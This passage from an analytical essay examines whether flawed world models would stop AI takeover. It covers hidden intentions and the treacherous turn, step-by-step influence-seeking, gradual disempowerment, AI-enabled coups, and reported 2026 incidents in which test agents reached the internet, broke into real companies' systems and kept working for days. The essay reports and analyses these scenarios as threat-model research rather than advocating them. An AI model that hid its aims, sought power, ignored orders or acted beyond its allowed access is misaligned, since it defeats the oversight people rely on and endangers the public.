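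Hiding its intentions would also require the AI to understand people well. According to the Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become very complicated. On this view, called the "sordid stumble", an AI with bad intentions would reveal them while it was still weak. Even rare slips would probably expose it eventually, just as rare errors add up over a long plan.

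Carlsmith raises the possibility that the kind of understanding that lets an AI see the benefits of power is closely related to the kind that lets it see how people would catch it. If the two develop together, AIs may make obvious mistakes for only a short period, or not at all, which would weaken this argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), argue that such obstacles would not save humanity from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The publisher's description says the AI "would crush us" and the contest "wouldn't even be close". If they are right about the gap in ability, the AI would need less precision, because it could make mistakes and still win.

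Suppose an AI estimates that it needs 100 units of strength to win, and that the error in such estimates has a standard deviation of 30 units. With 110 units, it wins about 63% of the time. With 200, it wins more than 99.9% of the time, although its model is no more accurate. Extra strength can make up for mistakes about how much strength is needed, but it helps less if the AI overlooks an entire kind of danger, as KataGo did.

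AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares think there is "one easy call" about superhuman AI, which is that people will lose control of it by default. A forecaster can predict this without knowing how events will unfold, just as a spectator can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. The AI would still have to find steps that work, as the grandmaster has to find the moves.

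The longer this would take, the more time people would have to notice. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", discusses whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. A review in Lawfare concludes that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

An inaccurate world model is most likely to cause an AI to fail if the AI is only slightly stronger than its opponents and has to act soon. It gives those opponents much less protection against an AI that can wait until it has a large lead.

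### Gaining influence step by step

An AI could seek power without relying on a single decisive attempt. Carlsmith notes that it could gain power mainly through largely peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence and, at first, gain most of it by being useful and seeming harmless. They make money for their owners and give reasonable policy advice so that more people will consult them.

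Steps like these recover the resources they use, and their results show fairly soon. They also leave room for many mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 business decisions in a row, and each time it gains or loses a tenth of what it has. If it is right 55% of the time, it typically ends up with about 150 times its original resources. If it staked everything on each decision, it would have a 5% chance of surviving the first five. Its model is equally poor in both cases, but smaller stakes let it complete a long series of dependent steps.

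Barak and Edelman's critic argued that the AI would not have to predict the distant future. It could also hire people who know things it doesn't. Competitors and regulators would respond to its growth, but it would have to hide only its aims, since its work could be legal. A failed product would cost it money without exposing those aims. But the calculation depends on the odds staying favorable as the AI grows, and a very large company usually faces more scrutiny than a small one.

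Carlsmith points out that harmful behavior by many uncoordinated AI systems can add up to a catastrophe that no one system causes, so the danger need not come from a single AI with a plan. Carlsmith thinks people's position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

But AI systems are not yet in control if people can take back their influence. In Christiano's account, society eventually depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Systems that seek influence then have less reason to keep cooperating. The breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, the disruption would put others in situations unlike their training, and those would fail too.

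This last stage could include a step that allows only one try, because a system that turned on people too early could lose everything it had gained. The system would have to judge whether people could recover, though it would not need to have predicted the crisis years earlier. A commenter on the essay objected that its language hides how violent the end might be, since by then AI systems would control the military forces that mattered. In that case the ending would resemble a sudden seizure of power, except that the AI systems would start from a much stronger position and have more room for error.

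Christiano also describes a version without open conflict. Military leaders give an order, and an automated army ignores it. They try to respond, but their response depends on other automated systems with the same problem.

### Losing influence without a plan

Christiano's essay begins with a different danger, in which machine learning helps people get what they can measure at the expense of what they want. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. But trial and error alone can't teach it to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding what it is doing and why it would help.

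As AI systems become better at trial and error, goals that are easy to measure become increasingly easier to reach than goals that are hard to measure. Companies raise their profits by manipulating customers. Police forces make people feel safer by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. People fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them, and they let machines choose the measures as well.

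Gaps in the AI systems' understanding contribute to this kind of harm. A system may be highly competent by its own measure, predicting exactly which messages raise reported satisfaction, while having a very poor model of what makes a life go well.

Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they form a self-sufficient network. Competition drives the process, and which companies take part matters little because others can replace any that drop out.

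One critic agreed that competition matters, but asked at what point a company that served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Such a company could be just as automated and efficient as the others. If every company did what its owners wanted, competition alone wouldn't explain the harm. The network would have to harm people in some other way, such as by leaving out those who own no shares.

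*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy even if each AI system did what it was told. The economy serves people partly because they choose what to buy and partly because production depends on their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose their main source of income, and with it much of their influence over what the economy produces.

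Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people because they don't need to tax them. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Suppose companies that keep people in charge of decisions grow 5% a year, and companies that hand decisions to AI grow 15%. If the more automated companies start with a tenth of the market, they will have more than half of it after 25 years. No company in this example has to change its policy, and no AI has to want power or think about society as a whole.

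Kulveit and colleagues expect that people who notice and object would find it difficult to resist, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In Christiano's account, people really would get richer for a while, so they would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and countries that slowed down would fall behind. Each company would get quick feedback through its profits, but people would take much longer to recognize the effect on human influence.

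The extent of the harm that would follow is uncertain. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but lose their say over the future. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford what they need to live. The argument rests mainly on incentives and historical comparisons. The researchers propose measuring trends such as the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, which would show whether the process was under way.

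The scenario also requires AI systems good enough to replace people in most kinds of work. Many specialized systems could do this together, each with an accurate model of its own field. But if LeCun and Marcus are right that current systems are unreliable, businesses may hesitate to give them authority. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index suggest that this unreliability may not hold automation back for long.

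*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed human labor and judgment, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

### Attacks that people direct

People who use AI to do harm can supply the aim and the overall plan, and the AI can supply skills they lack. The AI then needs to be good at the tasks they give it, but it may not need to know what the tasks are for. It could be wrong about much of the world without ruining the plan, as long as the people notice its mistakes.

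Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might seize control of a country. They could use AI to build weapons, take over military systems, or plan a political strategy. The group might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

A coup normally depends on predicting what many different people will do. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If obedient machines can do the work of 17 of them, the chance that everyone needed obeys rises to 73%. The plotters know no more about the remaining three officers than before, but their plan depends on fewer uncertain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly point out that governments today need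 soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

Plotters would have few chances to correct mistakes during the decisive hours of a coup, and opponents would respond. People and AI could correct each other's mistakes during preparation, but they could also reinforce them. For example, a leader who wants to hear that a coup will work may trust an overly optimistic AI. An attack meant only to destroy would require less knowledge than a coup because the attackers would not have to govern afterward.

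An AI's poor understanding of society does little to prevent misuse, because the people misusing it can supply much of the understanding it lacks. Poor understanding helps mainly if it also makes the AI bad at the tasks those people give it.

### Attempts that fail

An agent with a poor world model may fail and still do great harm. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached the internet during security tests and entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had falsely told its models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models mostly kept believing this while they attacked real companies. One took the date, 2026, as proof that it was in a simulation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that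 many of the company's agents kept working for days because they misunderstood how the test would be graded, though the extra work did not improve their scores.

These incidents show that agents can take many harmful steps in the real world while badly mistaken about their situation. They are much weaker evidence about long plans, because the agents improvised, got quick feedback, and could usually try something else when a step failed. Defenders also often noticed late or not at all. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusions on its own.

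Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realized that its target was real, but its oldest model carried on after realizing the same thing. A better world model will therefore make an agent less harmful only if the agent also cares about what it understands. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

A failed attempt can also warn people about worse ones. If each attempt by an AI to seize power has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. If the first attempt has a 5% chance but people learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most about 10%, however many attempts follow.

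Carlsmith calls early, correctable failures "warning shots" and thinks people may well learn enough from them to prevent a catastrophe. After nuclear accidents, for example, countries such as the United States built and used much less nuclear power than they otherwise might have. But climate change is still getting worse, even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

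The response to the 2026 incidents has also been mixed. OpenAI used the phrase "warning shot" itself, put its largest planned training run on hold, and began monitoring its agents more closely. But one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, more than a month before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant the agents' behavior was.

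Two members of the US Congress cited OpenAI's incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated July 13, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had disclosed anything, so the incident can't have prompted the bill. The bill would require developers to report certain serious events only if they happened outside structured testing, so it might not have required a report on this incident, which began in a test.

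Even a prompt response to a warning can fix the wrong problem. Carlsmith warns that penalizing an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act. Warnings may also become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting consequences, since a system that can foresee how people would catch it is less likely to make a revealing mistake. People could take the drop in warnings as evidence that they had solved the problem.
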